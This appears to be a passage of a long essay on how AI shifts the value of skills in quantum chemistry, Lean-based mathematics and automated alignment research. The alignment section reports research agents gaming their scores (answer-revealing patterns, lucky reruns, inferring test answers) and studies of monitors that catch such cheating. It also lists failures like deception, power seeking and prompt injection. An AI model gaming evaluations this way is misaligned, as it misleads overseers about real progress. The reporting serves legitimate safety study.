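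Tool-building fits none of the six classes, because it means making a tool rather than choosing or running one. It may also become easier to automate. Neese's team already generates the code for its most complicated methods automatically from equations. He expects AI at least to assist programmers, though in 2024 he was less sure that it could replace them. Someone would still have to decide what a package should do and keep millions of lines of code consistent.

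### Agents that run the calculations

Neese writes that experimental chemists can now use quantum chemistry without being experts in the theory or in programming. AI agents automate more of the remaining work. El Agente Q, which researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere introduced in 2025, plans calculations from a request in ordinary language, writes the input files, runs the calculations and tries to fix errors. Its developers tested it on six university-level course exercises and two case studies, and reported an average success rate above 87%.

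Course exercises have known answers and usually come with a suitable method, so this result mainly concerns tool operation and does not show whether an agent would have suspected the proton shuttle. Newer, more capable agents could run the same reaction through dozens of combinations of functional and solvent model. That would be useful in itself, because a chemist who saw a spread of 48 kcal/mol would know not to trust any single result, and researchers who pick their methods by hand have little reason to look for such a spread.

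The chemist still has to decide which mechanisms are worth comparing, whether the solvent model suits the reaction and how accurate the answer needs to be. An agent could advise on all three, but it cannot supply a missing measurement, such as the speed of a reaction with the oxygen blocked, by calculation alone. Laboratory work keeps its value where predictions are unreliable, as experimental protein structures have since AlphaFold2.

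### Ratings for computational chemistry

| Class of skill | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lost | A program did a year of calculations in 35 minutes, and packages spared most users from writing code |
| Tool operation | Gained, but at risk | The choice of functional has affected results since about 1990; coupled-cluster checks and AI agents now take over part of the work |
| Specification | Gained | Calculations covered only the mechanisms and solvent effects that chemists included, though nobody has measured the value of specifying them well |
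| Checking | Gained | Simple comparisons with known facts would have exposed some published errors; the evidence comes mainly from one difficult reaction |
| Problem choice | No evidence | The histories describe which methods chemists used, not whether choosing good questions paid off more |
| New evidence | Gained | Laboratory measurements overturned a mechanism that seven computational studies had supported |

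## Evidence from formalization projects and mathematicians' accounts on proof assistants

Mathematicians cannot settle a disputed proof by experiment, as Plata and Singleton did with their reaction mechanism, so for most of history they have relied on one another to read it. Computers began to take over some of this work in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove the four-colour theorem. The former mathematician Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that this started a debate over whether journals should accept such proofs. A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. In 2026 AI systems began to write Lean proofs far faster than people can, and to solve famous open problems.

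### How Lean checks a proof

Someone who uses Lean writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Slides by de Moura, who created Lean, use the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. A user could prove it like this:

1. Define "odd": n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k.
2. State the theorem: if n is odd, then n × n is odd.
3. Prove it with commands called tactics. Lean displays what remains to prove, and each tactic changes or completes that goal. Here the user replaces n with 2k + 1 and offers 2k² + 2k as the number that makes n × n odd. An algebra tactic then confirms that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

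Readers do not have to trust a proof's tactics, which can be long and complicated, or the AI model that may have chosen them. Lean turns the finished proof into basic logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. Other programs can repeat the check. The kernel is not infallible, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena Project, mentions a past bug in it in his post on the project's blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

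If the kernel accepts a proof, a reader needs to check only the definitions and the statement. For the theorem on odd numbers, that means reading two lines.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Arithmetic operations in Lean return a value for every input, so its designers had to choose values for cases that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0. Subtracting 3 from 2 also gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative.

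These conventions cause trouble when someone forgets them. The Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, for example, holds that exactly five powers of 2 are 7 more than a perfect square: 8, 16, 32, 128 and 32,768. A mathematician might write the condition as 2ⁿ − 7 = m², with n and m as natural numbers. In Lean, three more values of n satisfy it:

| n | 2ⁿ − 7 in ordinary arithmetic | 2ⁿ − 7 in Lean's natural numbers | Perfect square in Lean? |
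|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 57 | 57 | No |

Nobody could prove the correct theorem in this form, but the kernel would accept a proof that there are exactly eight solutions. Writing the condition as 2ⁿ = m² + 7 avoids subtraction and gives the right answer. Division can mislead in the same way. No number has a reciprocal of 0, but Lean accepts a proof that one exists because it defines 1/0 as 0.

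Buzzard gives an example of a misstatement that is easier to catch. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version that omits the word "positive" looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could compile, so anyone who tried to write one would eventually find the mistake. If a misstatement is true, trying to prove it doesn't expose the mistake in this way.

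Advanced theorems require much more reading. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The parts that matter are the definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

### When people wrote the proofs

Before 2025, formalizing a major theorem took a team years. Fifteen people spent six years on the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, according to a Chinese newspaper article by 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. New versions of Lean, which de Moura began in 2013, often broke older code, so volunteers had to keep repairing their libraries, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026).

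One project showed that formalizers did not need to understand a whole proof. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had finished a proof so intricate that he worried he had missed something. He asked Buzzard whether anyone could type it into Lean, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections. The team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean.

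Buzzard's own project, which aims to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, shows how people divided the work. He launched it in a talk, *On the ingredients for Fermat* (Buzzard, 2024). Richard Taylor, who had helped Andrew Wiles complete the original proof, planned the route with him. The team wrote a blueprint, a document that splits the proof into small lemmas and shows how they depend on one another. Volunteers could then pick a lemma and write the code for it. Breaking up the proof and choosing the definitions required skill in specification, while writing the code mostly required skill with the tool.

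That skill was gaining value, though from a low base. Buzzard received about £1 million for five years, and Imperial College London's project page, *Fermat's Last Theorem*, still thanks the funders for supporting "nonstandard research". Mathlib grew to 2.3 million lines in nine years.

### How quickly AI took over the code

In 2025 Buzzard helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory, a difficult part of number theory. In a July 2026 post, quoted at length in skybrian's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recalled that formalizing its main theorems had seemed "like a fantasy" at the time. An AI system formalized them within a year.

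| 2026 | What AI systems formalized |
|---|---|
| February–March | Two research papers by Mitchell Taylor and a colleague, in code of very poor quality |
| May | A counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, assuming a theorem from class field theory that takes over 100 pages to prove |
| June | The same counterexample with nothing assumed, in 1.2 million lines written over three weeks |
| July | A counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck, within four hours of Buzzard asking for it |
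| August | Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days |
| October | The classification of finite simple groups, in 24 days |

People did very little of the work of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports in its technical note that its staff wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They produced about 13 million lines and 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof used 29,500, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But the agents built on Mathlib and on code from Buzzard's project, so they relied on years of work by human formalizers.

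The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In early September 2026, a researcher whose team had formalized four of its key theorems with AI said a formalization of the full proof was still a very long way off. Axiom Math announced one less than eight weeks later.

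Axiom's staff had a larger role than Anthropic's. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), shows the blueprint the team gave the agents at the start and names 31 contributors, eight of them listed as mathematical contributors. The project also found a flaw in the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true, and Axiom proved it by another route.

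With AI, beginners can now do formalization work that used to take years of practice. Mitchell Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that he was probably the worst student in a 2025 course on Lean, but about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that AI had formalized his papers correctly. His collaborator Lukas Liehr had never used Lean before March 2026, became fluent within weeks, and has since produced several million lines with AI. That is more than Mathlib contains, although Mathlib's editors review its code far more carefully.

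Skill in writing Lean proofs therefore gained value for several years, then lost most of it within about eight months. In chess, by contrast, people could improve on a strong engine's play for nearly two decades. The Lean evidence comes from people who worked on the projects, whose accounts agree on the speed of the change but don't measure pay or jobs.

### The value of code that nobody reuses

Experienced formalizers say that part of their skill is still valuable. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven of them argue that formal code is worth little if nobody uses it. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof is useful mainly if it helps people generalize the result, connect it to other work or improve its definitions.

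In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A team of mathematicians already working on this found that the company's code for 8 dimensions was not worth the effort of cleaning up, so they discarded it and redid the work properly, with a lot of help from AI. Alex Kontorovich, whom Bessis quotes, calls the missing work "canonization", turning a one-off proof into general definitions and theorems that fit the rest of the library.

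Buzzard plans to continue his Fermat project for similar reasons. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about mathematics from Anthropic's proof. He had also promised his funders additions to Mathlib and a document for exploring the modern proof, which Anthropic did not formalize.

AI is getting better at building libraries too. When Anthropic announced its proof, Buzzard said that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon", according to a statement copied by a commenter into a forum thread started by jlebar (2026). His joint article six weeks later was less favourable, concluding that the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. Mitchell Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to put the core theory of Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, into a library within two months. In November Axiom released 16 million lines of code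 covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the result as the largest reusable library of formal mathematics. That is the company's description of its own product, and a better test would be whether mathematicians import the library into other projects over the next year or two.

### More results than people can read

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 contain solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the unreleased model behind them had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

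Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some formalizations were complete. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a lesser result.

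A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to refute it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), six accompanying papers contain further results, including a proof that there are infinitely many exceptions. A reader who knows only that Lean checked the work could easily think it checked all of these results.

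*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although Buzzard had noticed in July that AI was becoming very good at finding them.

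Lean makes this pace easier to handle, because an argument that is harder to follow no longer takes longer to check. When a colleague sent Buzzard the 12-page Grothendieck counterexample, he refused to read AI-written mathematics and asked for Lean code instead. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was right, that it used only concepts from Mathlib and that the proof compiled. The classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. As of November, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the success of the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

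Automatic checking has also changed how some mathematicians do research. Mitchell Taylor's papers on differential equations can exceed 100 pages and usually split into five or six parts. He and his collaborators formalize parts as they go, which lets them take bigger risks with the rest.

### What mathematicians now value

Many mathematicians have argued that theorems were never the main point of their work. They disagree about which other part will still need people.

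The Fields medallist Terence Tao emphasizes digesting proofs. In a passage quoted in Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, he explains that pure mathematicians often pose a problem because working on it and then studying the solution tends to advance the field. If AI solves the problem without showing how, the field may lose more than it gains. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard recounts an example from Scholze. Elliptic curves have a property called rank, and those of high rank are very hard to find. Two mathematicians who found a curve of rank 29 could explain it geometrically, but the later curves of rank 30 and 31 came as equations with no explanation.

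The main objection is that AI can explain proofs too. The mathematics account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a blogger who found most of OpenAI's manuscripts hard to read, but whose colleague got a better version of one by asking Claude to rewrite it. Good explanations may be scarce only because OpenAI did not ask its model for them. Even a clear text takes time to study, though, and AI cannot learn the material for the reader.

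Bessis considers definitions more important than theorems. He writes that the hard part of one of his best results was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. The proof took a few pages. He later used one of the new definitions to solve a well-known conjecture, which brought him most of the credit.

Bessis's own story also gives a reason for doubt. His most original concept was essentially the same as a construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he thinks a good language model might have spotted the similarity early on. A mathematician reads a few hundred articles in a career, but a model can train on all of them. Bessis also underestimated the speed of progress. In spring 2026 he imagined an AI laboratory proving the Riemann hypothesis with two million lines of Lean, but did not expect it to happen that way. *What does it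 mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved it that November with 17 million lines and a four-page note.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has also worked at OpenAI, writes in *Math after AI*, on the blog Windows on Theory, that anyone who hopes AI cannot pose problems, write exposition or build theories will be disappointed. He still wants people to understand the results, because an educated society is better able to control its future and because nobody can predict which questions asked out of curiosity will prove useful. Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, objects that AI systems can use one another's results without human understanding, so firms that insist on human understanding will lose to those that do not. Borretti's claim is a forecast, but Barak's argument is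 about what people should want, so it does not show that employers will pay for human understanding.

Baker expects AI to become as creative as the best mathematicians, and probably more so, leaving people mostly to curate, explain and teach. Critics can object that solving a problem differs from inventing a theory. Daniel Litt, who studied AI answers to ten research questions in early 2026, noted that human solvers often developed useful new concepts, while the models usually "just plow ahead". That objection has since weakened. Avigad and colleagues name two AI results, one on distances between points and one on the Riemann zeta function, that improved mathematicians' understanding and that others have built on.

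In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Jeremy Avigad accepts that AI will soon prove theorems better than people do and recommends that mathematicians help deploy the technology and adapt it to their own purposes. They cannot easily do this with models that a company keeps to itself. Baker notes that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing, on models that outsiders cannot use, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

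Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also wants mathematicians to decide what they want from their field instead of asking what will happen to it. Borretti replies that AI will have better taste, and that a person who chooses the problems will eventually do worse than one who simply lets the AI work. The two may mean different things by "choice". AI might become better at predicting which questions will lead to important results, but that would not determine what people find interesting. These interests are also not a skill that people can practise to gain an advantage.

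### Changes in hiring, journals and prizes

These views show what mathematicians value, but not which skills are scarce. People may also praise whatever part of their job seems safest. Buzzard suspects that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to those who prove the hardest theorems, whereas they now stress understanding. He does not think this change is an excuse, because prize-winning proofs have long brought new understanding. But mathematicians got little reward for explaining. Bessis quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

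If explaining and specifying had become scarce, universities and journals should have started to reward them more. There are many proposals but little evidence of change:

- **Hiring and promotion.** In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give credit for exposition, new questions and formalization, and put less weight on being first to prove a result that AI could produce easily. It even suggests letting job applicants leave out their future research plans for now.
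- **Journals.** Baker sits on several editorial boards and sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI did. But committees have long used publications as a sign of a mathematician's ability, so they will need another measure.
- **Conferences.** Organizers of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, were still surveying researchers in December about how it should change.
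- **Prizes.** None of these accounts mentions a major prize that has changed its criteria.

Companies have reacted faster. Bessis reports that many young mathematicians are joining AI laboratories, and Axiom's list of contributors includes Bhavik Mehta, who also worked on the human project to formalize sphere packing. This suggests that expert formalizers are still in demand, at least at firms building the tools that replace most of their coding. That demand may fall once the tools need less guidance.

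Others doubt that universities will ever pay for explanation. Hampshire, who is just starting out in mathematics, writes in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (2026) that departments pay people to prove theorems and expect everything else they do to lead to more theorems. If so, readable accounts could be what the field most lacks and still bring little income, as with bioinformatics and quantum chemistry software. An advisory group of senior mathematicians has asked AI companies to fund work on understanding the companies' results and to stop testing advanced problems on private models. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) against keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

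### Learning mathematics when AI can prove the lemmas

Doctoral students have usually learned by proving modest results, which AI can now prove for them. Buzzard knows a student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and who then wondered what the point was. Baker quotes his colleague Josephine Yu as saying that AI is "burning the ladders" for the next generation. Afrouzi and colleagues model this risk of people losing the tasks that used to teach them.

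Checking Lean code may not require practice in writing formal proofs by hand. Mitchell Taylor learned to check it in ten hours, but he already had a research career and knew what his theorems should say. A beginner would have to learn what a theorem should say some other way, perhaps by writing formal proofs by hand, which Taylor thinks may give the deepest understanding of a theorem. Nobody has yet compared students in this field who learn with and without AI, and the tools are too new for a shortage of competent checkers to have appeared.

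### Ratings for mathematics

| Class of skill | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lost | AI proves open problems and writes formal proofs of up to tens of millions of lines |
| Tool operation | Gained, then lost | Lean expertise attracted grants and volunteers, but by late 2026 a beginner could formalize research papers with AI |
| Specification | Gained, but at risk | Lean's guarantee depends on definitions and statements, and some code omits a paper's main theorem; in the Fermat project, AI agents wrote all but one of the statements |
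| Checking | Lost for the steps of a proof, gained for its statement | Lean checks every step, while few people have examined the longest sets of definitions |
| Problem choice | No evidence | Mathematicians argue that it matters more, but nobody has measured whether choosing well pays off more |
| New evidence | No evidence | Pure mathematics rarely depends on experiments |

Exposition falls outside the six classes. Mathematicians praise it more than before, but its market value has not visibly risen, and AI can already do some of it.

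## Evidence from experiments on automated alignment research

Alignment researchers can agree on a score for some problems, such as how often a model makes false statements under pressure, but they have no tool like Lean for checking whether an argument is right. In 2026 researchers gave AI agents problems that could be scored and compared the results with people's. Others tested how well models make judgments that can't be scored quickly, such as which research proposal is more promising.

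### An open problem with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this by letting a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, and the aim is for the strong model to do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the gap between them that the strong model recovers:

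gap recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a strong model that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. The agents used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model access. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers tuned existing methods and had far less working time.

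The agents' methods did not always work elsewhere. The researchers tried two of them on new mathematics and coding data, and one worked on both while the other worked only on mathematics. They also applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

Some human guidance helped. Nine agents that each started from a different, loosely described research direction improved faster and scored higher than nine that chose their own and soon converged on a few ideas. More detailed guidance seemed to hurt, as agents in early trials did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

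### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each one, they chose three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) for the agents to improve on, plus one that the agents never saw.

| Failure | Behaviour | Hidden test |
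|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | New questions, with a user who keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | A new kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Text adventure games not used before |
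| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Cases under European data protection law |
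| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each failure, the search for a fix went like this:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a ranking of the results so far, and chose a method to try.
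3. The agent described its method in a short paper before it had any results, so that it could not adjust the explanation to fit them.
4. Monitoring models compared the paper with the code. They rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used benchmark data.
5. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
6. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

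The agents repeated steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

### How the score worked

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose training raises a model's scores on three benchmarks from 50%, 60% and 80% to 75%, 80% and 85%. It has closed 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 of the gaps to 100%. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.40. If the third score had stayed at 80%, the geometric mean would have been zero, but the ordinary average would still have been 0.33. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another.

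A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities in mathematics, factual knowledge or following instructions. This check was loose, because a method could lower a model's score by about 11 points and still pass, according to an appendix in Anthropic's version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but ten falls in ten runs are unlikely to be due to chance.

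### Did the fixes carry over?

For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also used Petri, a tool that has one AI model invent scenarios and question another to draw out bad behaviour. The selected methods outperformed the original model in nearly all of these audits.

Most of the experiments used small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the researchers trained larger models with the same methods, the gains carried over for all ten failures. The larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the fix for deception worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These increases in size are still small compared with the gap to the most capable models.

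In another experiment, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised the model's audit score to 65% in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audits covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's training has to deal with many others.

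### Agents and experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The study's researchers then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

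The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. But the human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, each informed by earlier ones. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

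An agent cost about $4 an hour in model access, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, excluding processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

In a fairer test of the value of human ideas, the researchers gave both sides the same chance to improve, starting 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas did not help either. In the April study, however, assigned directions helped a lot. The later agents were newer models and had a survey of the literature, either of which could explain the difference.

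All the runs depended on earlier human work. For example, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy were versions of one approach that built on a published paper. In a single trial without the literature survey, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. For failures that researchers have studied closely, one more idea from an expert made no measurable difference. The experiment cannot show whether this holds for failures with no published research.

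### How agents exploit a flawed measure

An agent that tries hundreds of methods is likely to find any weakness in how it is scored. In the April study, agents found patterns in the data that revealed answers, kept the luckiest of many repeated runs, and worked out some test answers from changes in the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

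The August study had stronger protections, including hidden benchmarks and checks of the code. A monitoring model still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a method the researchers reported.

That rate counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how much monitors miss. They collected 169 records of AI research runs that contained cheating, including 128 in which they had planted it. A typical record had 264 commands, one of them a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the cheating commands it found with how many of the commands it flagged were cheats.

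Expert knowledge can still help with this kind of checking. Li and colleagues cite a case in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Some agents stopped training the moment they reached the target. METR needed the competition's maintainer to distinguish these fragile gains from real improvements.

### The value of designing measures

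Because agents follow a score so closely, the quality of their work depends heavily on what the score measures. In the August study, methods that the agents tuned on only one benchmark did not carry over to the hidden test. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve without exploiting them.

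Agents might take over that work too. Li and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, asked an agent to build benchmarks for testing other research agents, and varied how much direction people gave it. One benchmark tested whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. The table shows two models' scores on the best version the agent built. A lower score means a harder test, which is more useful for finding what models cannot do.

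| Direction from people | Score of the model that built the test | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent also chose the topic) | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 66 |

A run on a different benchmark had stalled with the model's score above 92. After a person gave three practical instructions, such as setting tasks that take several hours, the score fell to 64. In a copy of the run without this advice, it fell only to 88.

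This is the most direct evidence that skill in specification is worth more when agents do the rest. But each setting was tested in a single run with ten tasks, and the detailed instructions came with selected sources, so it is unclear which of the two helped. A hard benchmark is also not necessarily a good one. The researchers had a model reject faulty versions, but the same model had built them. They expect the need for human direction to change as models improve.

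### What people still supplied

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), people's only meaningful role in the April study was setting the direction. This involved several kinds of work, which the August study also required.

| What people supplied | Examples | Class of skill |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Choosing weak-to-strong supervision, and later ten failures that a deployed model might plausibly show | Problem choice |
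| The measures | Choosing benchmarks, combining them into one score and removing patterns that gave answers away | Specification |
| The rules | Banning the use of stronger models' answers and limiting training time | Specification |
| The hidden tests | Finding new data, subjects or formats to show whether a fix carries over | Checking |
| The quality control | Reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each benchmark before accepting it | Checking |

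Nearly all of this happened before the agents started. Agents could probably do some of it, such as reading sample questions, but these experiments did not test whether they would do it well.

### Choosing the next step

Research taste covers several choices, and models are much better at some than at others. They do best when an experiment gives a quick answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts, who had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, on eight new AI research tasks. The experts and models only described experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. A model's multiplier was 2 if it needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 40 hours.

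The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) compared with the best expert attempt on each task, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast feedback and easily verified results, so the multiplier may be lower on slower work.

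Anthropic tested the same kind of choice in its own researchers' work. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments from these sessions when the researcher took a wrong turn that delayed the work. Various Claude models received the record up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could read how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the proposed one was better.

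Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The sample favours the models because it included only moments when the person had chosen badly, so even a mediocre suggestion could look better. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, where the models won only about 20% of the time. If a model won 64% of the time when the researcher had chosen badly and 20% of the time otherwise, it would win more than half of all research decisions only if at least 68% of the researchers' choices were bad, which seems unlikely.

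The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the suggested steps, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred suggestions that resembled its own.

### Predicting the rest of a safety paper

*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, a July 2026 post by Dani Roytburg and a co-author, tests whether models can plan the experiments that turn an early finding into a convincing paper. The researchers took four recent alignment papers and removed everything except the main finding. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any matched the paper's original experiments. The table shows the average number of matches over four runs.

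| Model | Model Spec Midtraining (8 hidden) | Prefill Awareness (12 hidden) | Alignment Pretraining (9 hidden) | Conditional Misalignment (7 hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
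| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

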